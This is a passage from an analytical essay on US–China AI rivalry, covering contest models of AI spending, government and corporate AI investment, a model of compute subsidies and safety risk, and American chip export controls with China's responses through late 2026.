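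Weaker feedback could still lengthen a lead. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gains from it were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected them to become decisive within a few years. The companies with the most chips would then gain the most, even if their lead in compute stayed the same.

### The atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. This lead was much longer and more complete than any country's lead in AI, but it gave the United States little power over Soviet behaviour. Communists took control of Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June Stalin blockaded West Berlin, and Truman responded with an airlift. He also sent bombers to Britain, but they weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs. The monopoly may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but historians can't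 be sure that Stalin would otherwise have ordered one.

One reason was that the United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948 and few aircraft that could deliver them. Truman was also unwilling to start another war. And the monopoly ended earlier than American intelligence had expected, partly because Soviet spies had obtained the design of the plutonium bomb, which Soviet scientists closely copied for their first bomb.

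Some differences between atomic bombs and AI suggest that a monopoly in AI would give its holder a larger advantage than a monopoly in bombs. AI helps to design its successors, which a bomb can't do. A developer with enough chips can run thousands of copies of a new model at once, so it could use the model for hacking right away, although factories would still have to build any drones or missile defences. Governments can also use AI every day without killing anyone, so the reluctance that kept the bomb unused after 1945 would restrain them less.

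Other differences suggest that a lead in AI would be shorter and harder to exploit than the American nuclear monopoly. The Soviet Union had to build reactors and find uranium before it could test a bomb, whereas a country that trails in AI already has most of what it needs and can download strong models. China can also answer a nuclear attack by destroying American cities, which the Soviet Union couldn't do in 1948. The United States would therefore have less freedom to exploit a short AI monopoly than it had then, unless AI could protect it from retaliation.

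## What rivalry does to spending on AI

How much a government spends to get ahead in AI depends on how much it thinks a lead is worth, and a rival that values a lead equally will match that spending. In a standard economic model of this problem, two states can both spend a great deal without changing either one's chances of getting ahead.

### A contest for a prize

Suppose two states compete for a prize worth V. A state that spends x against a rival that spends y wins with probability x/(x + y), so a state that accounts for 60% of the spending has a 60% chance. Neither gets its money back. The economist Gordon Tullock analysed this contest in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980), with lobbying in mind. A state's expected payoff is

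V × x/(x + y) − x.

The state should keep adding money until one more unit of spending adds only one unit to the first term. In calculus, that condition is

V × y/(x + y)² = 1.

Because the states are alike, they spend the same amount. Setting y equal to x gives V/(4x) = 1, so each spends V/4. If the prize is worth 100, each spends 25. If both spent only 10, one more unit would raise a state's chance of winning from 50% to 52.4%, adding 2.4 to its expected winnings at a cost of 1. If both spent 25, one more unit would add slightly less than it cost.

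If the prize is worth 200, each state spends 50 and still has an even chance of winning. Both would be better off if they went back to spending 25, but either could then gain by spending more, so they face a prisoner's dilemma over their budgets.

The prize, V, is the difference in value between winning and losing, so it rises as much with the harm from defeat as with the gain from victory. If winning is worth 60 and losing is worth −40, V is 100. Concern for relative gains also raises spending. A state that subtracts k times its rival's payoff from its own behaves as if the prize were worth (1 + k)V. If V is 100 and k is 1, each state spends 50, so their combined spending equals the prize.

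When n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V, each spends V(n − 1)/n², and the total is V(n − 1)/n. For a prize of 100, total spending is 50 with two rivals, 80 with five and 90 with ten. The total can also depend on whether rivals set their budgets simultaneously or in turn. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) notes that two equal rivals spend the same either way, but finds that larger groups spend more when they move in turn. For the same prize, three rivals spend a total of about 79 in turn and 67 simultaneously.

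AI developers compete over successive generations of models. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) analyzes rivalry of this kind as a series of battles for one prize. Suppose a prize of 100 goes to the first state to win two battles. Each state spends about 16 on the first. The winner then spends 14 on the second and the loser only 5, because the loser would have to win twice in a row. If the loser wins the second battle, both spend 25 on the third. Total spending averages 64, compared with 50 for a single battle. In this example, a state that falls behind spends less than its rival, yet China has set up new funds since the United States restricted its access to chips. Either Beijing thinks it can still catch up, or it expects to benefit from AI whoever is ahead.

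The basic contest model leaves out benefits that don't depend on a country's rank. If every dollar a country spends on AI returns 40 cents through better hospitals and factories, a dollar of spending has a net cost of 60 cents, and each state spends about 42 instead of 25. Its net cost is still only 25 after counting the benefits. If each dollar returned more than a dollar, the country should invest even without a rival. Rivalry may also push governments to fund basic research they had neglected. The size of an AI budget therefore doesn't show how much of it is waste, because that depends on what the country would have spent without a rival.

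The model also assumes that the share of the prize lost to spending doesn't depend on the size of the prize. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) shows that this share grows with the prize when there are many contestants, luck affects their results, and costs rise with the square of effort. The contestants can then spend more than the prize is worth. In a contest like that, claims that superintelligence is worth almost any price would lead to especially wasteful spending.

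### Public money

American officials have cited competition with China to justify the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. Liu (2026) reports in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that the mission's director, Darío Gil, warned that the United States must not fall behind China in AI-enabled science.

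The Genesis Mission's budget is modest for its goal. By November 2026, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had promised another $2.5 billion in compute, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Both chambers of Congress had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft capped funding for the department's Genesis work at about $468 million. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. Some have little to do with rivalry. MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* reports that the agencies will study the causes of chronic disease as well as speed up the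 design of nuclear weapons components.

Meanwhile, the White House asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House official quoted by Liu, points out that the foundation paid for decades of research that led to today's AI. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Even if he is right, the overall request puts a programme that officials can present as part of a race ahead of the basic research that markets are least likely to fund.

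Federal support for chips is larger. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for manufacturing incentives, including up to $6.6 billion for TSMC's plants in Arizona. Chipmakers also receive a tax credit, which Congress raised in 2025 from 25% to 35% of their investment. Federal support for power includes a $1 billion loan, which the Department of Energy announced in November 2025, to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's electricity.

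China's government finances more of its AI industry directly. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes its "guidance funds", which channel state money into industries Beijing wants to build. Over two decades they have raised commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion), and nearly a quarter of the money they invested between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related firms. The national chip fund received 138.7 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. In January 2025, days after Washington tightened its chip controls, two ministries set up an AI fund of 60 billion yuan. Less than a year later, Beijing launched a venture fund of 100 billion yuan, which also invests in fields such as biotechnology.

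Chinese plans for infrastructure run to trillions of yuan, but adding them up would count some projects twice. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国拟有序部署十万卡级智算集群 加大国产晶片适配力度* reports an industry ministry plan for 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure, including mobile networks, from 2026 to 2030. *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push* (Avcioglu, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of a five-year plan for 2 trillion yuan of data centres, run mostly by state firms. At least 80% of technology such as AI chips would come from domestic suppliers. Beijing hadn't confirmed that plan when the report appeared in June 2026.

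The ministry wants China's AI computing capacity to grow from 1,590 exaflops in 2025 to 9,800 in 2030 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году* puts capacity at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, 146% more than a year before. Reaching the target from there would take growth of only about 37% a year. The target therefore doesn't look like a plan to expand as fast as possible, though the ministry may have chosen a number it was sure to meet.

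Some Chinese spending looks wasteful, partly because localities compete with one another. The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026) describes a commentary in a Communist Party publication complaining that some localities had rushed to secure land and bought chips without finding out what customers needed. Nationwide, only 71.4% of data-centre racks were in use at the end of June 2026. Advanced computing power was also scarce, because many older data centres can't house AI servers. Xi warned against blind competition in October.

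Other governments' headline figures often include money they hope someone else will spend. The European Commission launched its InvestAI initiative in February 2025 to mobilise €200 billion, but €150 billion of this was to come from companies and investors. In 2024, India's government approved about $1.2 billion over five years for its IndiaAI Mission, partly to let start-ups and researchers rent chips cheaply. In the Gulf, public and private money are hard to separate because state-owned investors back the main AI companies. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, an AI company launched in May 2025. In the same month, the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that is meant to draw five gigawatts of power.

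### Private money

Companies spend far more on AI than governments do, especially in the United States. Hindustan Times' *How China gets better bang for its buck than America in AI* cites a forecast that American technology companies' capital spending on data centres may pass $740 billion in 2026. At that rate, they would spend in two and a half days what federal agencies have committed to the Genesis Mission. The same article puts Chinese companies' expected investment at less than a tenth of the American total.

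Chinese companies have since increased their spending. Alibaba's capital spending reached 50.5 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026 and Tencent's reached 81.4 billion, more than Tencent spent in all of 2025, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars, Anxieties about Profit Payback*. At this rate, the two companies alone would spend about a tenth of the American figure in a year. But Tencent paid for some computing power in advance, so its spending that quarter may be unusually high.

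| Spender | Amount | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| **American technology companies** | $740 billion in 2026 (forecast) | $740 billion |
| **Alibaba and Tencent** | 132 billion yuan in one quarter | $75 billion |
| **Chinese state data-centre plan (unconfirmed)** | 2 trillion yuan over five years | $59 billion |
| **CHIPS Act manufacturing incentives** | $39 billion over five years | $8 billion |
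| **IndiaAI Mission** | $1.2 billion over five years | $0.2 billion |

Most of the American private spending would probably happen without China. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI compete with one another for customers, and in the contest model five equal companies spend 80% of the prize without any government involvement. Investors also judge the spending by the profit they expect, and they reacted badly in July 2026 when Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its planned AI spending for the year to as much as $205 billion. Global Times' *As ‘AI bubble’ debate heats up, what’s the impact on China* attributes the American "arms race" largely to hopes of high valuations. The state-run newspaper has reason to make American companies look reckless, but its explanation fits how they behave.

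Rivalry between states still affects private investment, mostly through rules and permits. The Straits Times' *When China laughs at the US' AI boom* reports that a backlash against data centres contributed to the Republicans' defeat in the November 2026 midterm elections and could slow construction. If officials override local opposition because they fear China, rivalry increases investment, but the increase doesn't appear in any public budget. Nobody has measured this effect, but if it accounted for only 5% of the $740 billion, it would be $37 billion, about seven times the agencies' commitments to Genesis.

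In China, rivalry has partly replaced private money with public money. Wang reports that foreign investors' share of Chinese venture deals, by value, fell from 54.8% in 2018 to about 20% in 2023 as tensions with the United States rose. Beijing's own crackdown on technology companies in 2021 also drove investors away. By 2024, state capital made up 82% of new contributions to venture funds. The timing of the 60-billion-yuan AI fund suggests that American chip controls also encouraged new state spending, although the chip fund is older than the controls.

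Those controls also limit what Chinese companies can buy. In August, Hindustan Times doubted that Alibaba could get enough good chips to carry out its plan to invest $53 billion in AI between 2026 and 2028. At its third-quarter pace, Alibaba's total capital spending would pass that sum in two years, so the shortage seems to have held it back less than the article suggested.

### States that cannot lead

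Most countries have good reason not to enter this contest. In the contest model, a third state facing two equal leaders does best to spend nothing if it would need to spend more than twice as much as they do for the same result. A country without large AI companies, chipmakers or cheap power could easily be in that position.

*The Great AI Game* (Späth 2026), an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, argues that such countries would be mistaken to copy the United States and China. No other state can control every input to AI, whatever it spends, so each has to choose whom to depend on and on what terms, which Späth calls "managed dependency". His claim that the two leaders are in a winner-takes-all race is more doubtful, for the reasons Ding gives, but his advice to other countries doesn't depend on it.

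Using a foreign model is the cheapest choice. A government that wants AI for its tax office can rent an American model or run a free Chinese one, and will usually be only months behind the frontier. Once the government has a copy of an open model, nobody can take it back, but the government still needs chips to run it and relies on foreign developers to keep publishing new versions. If the leading companies stop others from training models on their models' outputs, a practice called distillation, countries that rely on free models will fall further behind.

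A country can get better terms by aligning itself with a supplier. The United Arab Emirates has promised to invest heavily in the United States, and American companies are helping to build the Abu Dhabi campus with American chips. Competition between the leading countries helps such a buyer, as when Washington hurried to answer Huawei's offer to Egypt. But it helps only while the buyer can plausibly choose either side. Once the buyer's data centres, software and engineers all depend on one supplier, it has less bargaining power.

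Governments that pay for "sovereign" AI, meaning capacity under their own control, are mostly buying insurance. Japan has put more than $16 billion of public money into Rapidus, a start-up that aims to mass-produce advanced chips. Suppose losing Taiwanese chips would cost Japan $400 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is then $4 billion a year. If Rapidus could prevent half of that loss, the investment would pay for itself in eight years, but if it could prevent only a tenth, that would take 40 years. The value of a national data centre full of Nvidia chips also depends on which losses it can prevent. It protects a country against a foreign cloud company cutting off service, but not against an American ban on chip sales.

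A small country that controls an indispensable link in the supply chain has influence that it couldn't get by building models. Taiwan hopes that the world's dependence on TSMC will deter a Chinese attack, so it keeps the company's most advanced production at home even as the United States and Germany subsidise TSMC plants on their own soil. The influence that the Netherlands gets from ASML is limited because the company's machines contain American components, and Washington has used that dependence to press the Dutch government to refuse export licences for China. Späth argues that China's hold on rare earths gives it more freedom because no other country has comparable leverage over the supply. Other governments respond to such chokepoints by paying for alternatives, so a country that uses its link too often may lose it.

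### Cheap compute and safety

A government that makes compute cheaper affects the safety of AI development as well as its speed, because developers also use compute for safety research. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask whether a lower price makes a race safer or more dangerous. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of total performance, as in the basic contest. If a disaster occurs, nobody gets the prize and everyone suffers a loss.

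If a developer spends Xp units of compute on performance and Xs on safety, it gets

performance p = B × Xp^β

safety s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents β and α measure how fast performance and safety, respectively, improve with more compute, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a better model safe. The safety score s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a score of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one.

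When the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes them safer if θ is greater than α/β, and cheaper compute makes them safer if θ is less than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so α/β is 1, and a developer with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster doubles its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 1.5, its chance falls to about 88%, because the better model creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. If θ is 0.5, its chance rises to about 91%.

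Subsidising a single developer so heavily that the others cannot compete brings the risk of disaster close to zero, since the favoured developer no longer has to hurry and can do a great deal of safety work. A smaller subsidy may increase the risk. The near-zero risk also depends on developers caring about performance only because it helps them win. Jensen and colleagues admit that if better AI is valuable in itself, even a developer without rivals might not become perfectly safe. This seriously limits how well the result applies to states, which want AI for their economies and armies whoever is ahead.

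If a government can afford only a moderate subsidy, the best recipient depends on how much harder better models are to make safe. Suppose one developer turns compute into performance more efficiently than its rival, and either could cause a disaster. When better models are much harder to make safe, subsidizing the more efficient developer is safer than subsidizing its rival, because a wider gap puts less pressure on the leader. In the main example, giving no subsidy is safer still. When better models are about as easy to make safe as weaker ones, helping the weaker developer is the better choice, because a wide gap would tempt that developer to cut corners.

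Giving compute to the more careful developer works reliably only in special circumstances. If only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and one developer thinks safety is far easier to achieve than the other does, a government should help the one that thinks it is hard. If their views differ only somewhat, the subsidy may do more good if it goes to the less careful one. The same can happen when the developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. A careless developer that falls behind gives up more safety to keep up than a careful one would.

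Jensen and colleagues did not prove that these results always hold, but found them by solving the model for many combinations of parameter values. They cite some evidence from early language models that safety improves with compute, but nobody has measured θ for systems that could cause a disaster.

Actual subsidies are usually closer to the moderate kind than to the kind that ends a race. 24 Chasa's *КМГ* reports that the city of Beijing has spent more than 700 million yuan on compute subsidies since 2023, which cut costs by over 15% for nearly 100 companies. A discount that small, spread over so many companies, can't remove the pressure to compete. In the model, its effect on safety depends mainly on θ, which city officials can't know. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying an arrangement in which a developer gets cheap compute only if it commits to a certain level of safety.

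## Whether denying inputs to a rival secures a lead

A state can also get ahead by slowing its rival down. If it cared only about its own gains, it would have little reason to refuse to sell chips, because it would lose the revenue and get nothing in return. It has more reason to refuse if it also values its rival's losses. Suppose that when the United States refuses to sell chips, it loses 2 units and China loses 6. If the United States values each unit China loses at k units of its own, refusing is worth 6k − 2, so the United States benefits when k exceeds 1/3. Refusing may be worth less after several years, because China can learn to make its own chips, while American companies may never get their customers back.

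### How a chokepoint loses its value

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, explain that a state's power to deny rivals access comes from the shape of economic networks. Many global networks run through a few hubs, such as SWIFT, which banks use to send payment messages. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it. It can also cut an adversary off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage a state gets from its position in a network.

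The United States claims jurisdiction over advanced chips that foreign firms make with American technology, so it can decide which Chinese orders TSMC may fill in Taiwan.

This advantage lasts only while the target has no substitute, and using a chokepoint gives the target a reason to find one. Suppose that losing foreign chips would cost China 20 a year, and that building an industry to replace them would cost 100. If China sees a 5% chance of a cut-off each year, it expects to lose 1 a year, and the new industry would take 100 years to pay for itself. Once the United States cuts off the chips, the industry pays for itself in five years. If the United States then lifts the control but China sees an even chance of another cut-off each year, the industry still pays for itself in ten years, so lifting the control doesn't undo its effect on China's plans.

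A chokepoint loses its value more slowly when the substitute is harder to make. German chemists replaced Chilean nitrates in time to keep Germany fighting in the First World War. To replace the best foreign chips, China would probably need its own version of the lithography machines that only ASML makes.

### American controls since 2022

In October 2022 the United States announced its first sweeping restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking technology to China. Nvidia responded by designing chips, such as the H800, that fell just below the performance limits. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* recounts that a year later Washington tightened the limits, extended them to countries in the Middle East and applied them to overseas companies headquartered in China.

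In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers, and controlled the export of some model weights. Companies and allied governments protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but didn't formally replace it until November 2026. For those 18 months, companies in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese developers over the internet.

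Policy on direct sales changed more often. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to comply with the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China by requiring a licence. It reversed itself in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the much more powerful H200, with a 25% fee for the government. The next month the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

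The November 2026 rule deals mainly with rented compute. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of calculations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H200 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, which gives it about 16,000 units, so 750 H200s reach the limit.

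The limit is low for a developer at the frontier. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate about as fast as H200s, to train its V3 model of December 2024. With 750 chips, the same training would take about five months, and leading models have grown since then. Renting a little compute in many places wouldn't help much, because the rule counts linked data centres together. But the rule is not a ban, because the Commerce Department will consider each application on its merits, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Companies also don't need a licence for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what to show people on social media.

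The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of smuggling to China. It drops the Biden administration's control on model weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

A separate part of the rule stops independent packaging and testing firms from certifying that a Chinese design falls outside the American limits, which had allowed TSMC or Samsung to deliver the chips without a licence. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers* relays a Financial Times report that both companies stopped some deliveries, including smartphone chips, while they applied for licences. Chinese designers will mostly have to use TSMC's older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*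 (2026).

### China's response

China controls materials that American manufacturers need. In 2025 it accounted for 99% of primary gallium, about 80% of natural graphite and 36% of mined antimony worldwide, according to American government estimates quoted in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It put controls on seven rare earths in April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, and broadened them that October.

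China's measures got results quickly. They helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war, according to The Straits Times. Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea at the end of October, and China then suspended the measures for a year.

Since then Beijing has maintained the threat without carrying it out. On 17 November 2026, the day after Washington released its rule on data centres, China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. A week later the ministry extended the suspension of the minerals ban, but only until 27 January 2027. The pause on further rare-earth controls ends with the trade truce on 10 January. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie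 Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, notes that exporters still need licences and still may not sell to the American military.

The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted by NDTV, thinks that Beijing needs Trump's goodwill to prevent further chip controls, so it won't risk the truce by restricting rare earths again. This would explain why China protested loudly but did little. A two-month suspension also keeps up the pressure on American negotiators. But it reminds American buyers that their supplies may stop, and American officials are already urging other countries to find new suppliers. China's chokepoints can lose their value just as America's can, and antimony will probably be easier to replace than gallium.

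Beijing has also limited what its own companies may import. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that it let in the first H200s only in August 2026, for ByteDance and Tencent. Most of the chips the two companies could buy had to stay outside the mainland. James thinks the H200s came too late for Nvidia, because Chinese chips had taken over the market. Together with the state funds for chipmaking, these import limits protect Chinese chipmakers from a better foreign product while they improve their own.

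### How many chips got through

The US government approved far more AI chips for sale to China than China received. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). But Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in one quarter before it stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

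By a rough calculation, the approved chips would perform about 870 exaflops if all of them were H200s. That is a third of the AI computing capacity China had at the end of September 2026, provided the Chinese figure counts the same kind of calculation. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 chips, or about 3% of China's capacity. American policy permitted a large increase in Chinese compute, and Beijing's import limits are one reason most of it didn't happen.

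Smuggling adds an unknown amount. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro with scheming to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China, including servers full of Nvidia chips. If the charges are true, the scheme was worth slightly more than Nvidia's licensed sales in its best-documented quarter. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) also cites a Reuters report that a Chinese university on an American blacklist, with close ties to the army, bought H200s in October.

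Better tracking might help. Nvidia has built optional software that could show which country a chip is in, but it opposes a bill that would make location checks compulsory. According to Reuters, Congress may add the bill to the defence legislation it expects to pass in December 2026. These checks would catch smuggled chips, but not chips that stay legally in Malaysia and run a Chinese company's models. The November rule covers those chips only if suppliers find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns those customers.

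### What the controls slowed and what they hastened

Chinese developers have described the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the embargo on high-end chips was his company's problem, and that money never had been. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, told the People's Daily in June 2025 that his company's chips were still a generation behind American ones, and that it compensated by linking many of them together. That month Kessler estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Chinese production has probably grown a good deal since, but Chinese companies' attempts to buy American chips suggest that it still did not meet demand in 2026. Even if the applications for 3.4 million chips were inflated, companies with enough good chips at home would not have needed so many.

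It is harder to say how much of the gap in compute comes from the controls. By one estimate, the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. But Chinese companies were expected to invest less than a tenth as much in 2026. Spending alone might therefore explain a tenfold gap, and the controls only the remaining factor of 1.6. That figure probably understates the controls' effect, because some Chinese companies would spend more if they could buy better chips.

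By the same estimate, a 16-fold compute advantage is worth about 13 months of progress, or a little over three months for each doubling. On that basis, a control that halves China's compute adds about three months to the American lead. That could matter a great deal to someone who expects a short, decisive contest, but much less to someone who expects decades of gradual adoption.

The controls also failed to stop China's AI computing capacity from more than doubling in the year to September 2026, although the total doesn't separate Chinese chips from foreign ones.

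The controls probably sped up China's existing effort to make its own chips, by giving Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. But four years after the first controls, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a leading Chinese chipmaker, still couldn't make enough chips to meet demand, Asianet Newsable reports. When Nvidia's chips ran short, Baidu's chip unit and ByteDance looked for other supplies and became Samsung customers. The controls on Nvidia thus led them to another foreign supplier, and in November Washington restricted that supplier too.

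The evidence supports only the limited claim that American export controls have made it harder for Chinese companies to train and run large models. The controls have also given Chinese chipmakers a protected market, but this has not yet made China self-sufficient. In late 2026 Beijing's own import limits were also contributing to China's chip shortage, so the American controls were not responsible for all of it.

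### Time now against leverage later

Supporters of export controls argue that they buy time when it matters most, while critics argue that they make China stronger afterwards. Both can be true. Suppose that without controls, China would import 100 units of AI chips a year, and its own production would start at 10 units and grow by 20% a year. With controls, imports would fall to 20 units, but domestic production would grow by 50% a year because Chinese chipmakers would have more customers and more state support.

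| Years after the controls begin | China's yearly supply without controls | China's yearly supply with controls |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 110 | 30 |
| **3** | 117 | 54 |
| **6** | 130 | 134 |
| **9** | 152 | 404 |

For the first five years, the controls keep China well behind. From the sixth year on, China gets more chips each year than it would have without them, and the United States can no longer threaten to cut off most of China's supply. The controls were a good decision if decisive AI arrives in year four, but probably a mistake if it arrives in year ten or never. Amodei's case for strict controls therefore depends on his short timeline.

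The result depends heavily on how much the controls speed up Chinese production. If production would have grown by 40% a year without them, the controls would keep China's supply lower until year eight. At 50%, they would keep it lower indefinitely. Beijing wanted chip independence long before 2022, and a lack of lithography machines limits Chinese production more than a lack of customers does. Both facts support the case for the controls. That case would weaken if Chinese factories began to supply good AI chips in large numbers within the next few years.

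A government can also reduce this drawback by choosing carefully what to withhold. Restrictions on finished chips immediately give Chinese chipmakers customers, while restrictions on chipmaking machines hold those chipmakers back. Restricting the machines is therefore less likely to speed up China's independence, unless China learns to build them itself.

Denying inputs to a rival also hurts the seller. American companies lose revenue that could have funded research, and foreign companies learn that using an American component can lose them a customer. Holland & Knight notes that chip designers in Israel, a close American partner, can't get the easier treatment that the November rule offers to designers in other friendly countries. As such rules inconvenience more countries, more of them will welcome a supply chain that Washington can't control.

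Controls also affect what the target believes about the state that imposes them. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, presents the November rule as protection against threats to national security. China's Commerce Ministry called it an attempt to suppress China's AI development, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. The Chinese reading has some basis, since Morrison Foerster, an American law firm, describes the controls as an effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI, civilian as well as military. This is Jervis's problem of telling defence from offence. A rule meant to keep chips from the Chinese army also holds back Chinese hospitals and banks, so Beijing can't tell from the rule alone how much harm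 Washington intends.

Cutting China off from TSMC could weaken the protection that Taiwan hopes to get from the company, because China would lose less if an attack on Taiwan destroyed TSMC's factories.

### Whether the sales fit a search for relative advantage

A government that puts relative advantage first (one with a high k) should refuse a sale that helps China much more than it helps the United States. The Trump administration promised to stay ahead of China, so its approval of hundreds of thousands of such sales needs explaining.

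Perhaps American officials thought that China would gain little from the chips, or that cheap American chips would keep it dependent on the United States. The H200 is not Nvidia's best chip, and the Commerce Department approved only about a quarter of what companies asked for. The Chinese government seems to have taken dependence seriously, since it limited the imports. But a government that wanted to undercut Huawei would want American chips to be cheap in China, and a 25% fee makes them more expensive.

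The United States may also have allowed the sales to ease the trade war. If it feared losing its supply of rare earths, it could have let China have some chips while still thinking about relative advantage. Trump cleared the H200 within weeks of China suspending its mineral controls, which fits this explanation. But it would be an odd concession, because Beijing then kept most of the chips out.

Commercial motives explain more of the details. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months before Washington eased the licensing rules, according to izvestia.kiev.ua's *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю*. Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. According to a congressional summary of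 testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, the department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions for the sales, and Nvidia collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance. More than 30% of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon lists as backed by the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, the former official, called this "astonishing", Outlook India reported. These approvals are hard to reconcile with a government that cared mainly about its military lead.

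The November rule is equally hard to reconcile with a government that cared mainly about sales. Washington released it three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, at some risk to the truce. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but according to its own announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it. A week later Trump helped Huang, who had resigned over a scandal, get his job back. Different people in the same administration appear to have very different values of k, and policy changes with who has the most influence. Most game-theoretic models of the race leave this out because they treat each state as a single player with fixed aims.

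By alternating between selling chips to China and refusing to, Washington supplies some of the chips while still giving China strong reason to replace them. Selling freely might keep China dependent on American chips, while consistently refusing might keep it short of them for some years. Chinese officials may expect stricter controls from the Congress that takes office in January 2027, where Democrats have signalled that they will press for them. That expectation would give Beijing reason to keep building its own industry even when Trump offers to sell.

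## Whether competition makes developers take more risk

Selling or withholding chips changes how close a race is, and formal models predict that rivals in a close race will give up precautions for speed. Those models can't show that anyone really behaves this way. Better evidence comes from experiments in which people or AI models play a simple race game, and from what AI companies did in 2026.

### People in a simulated race

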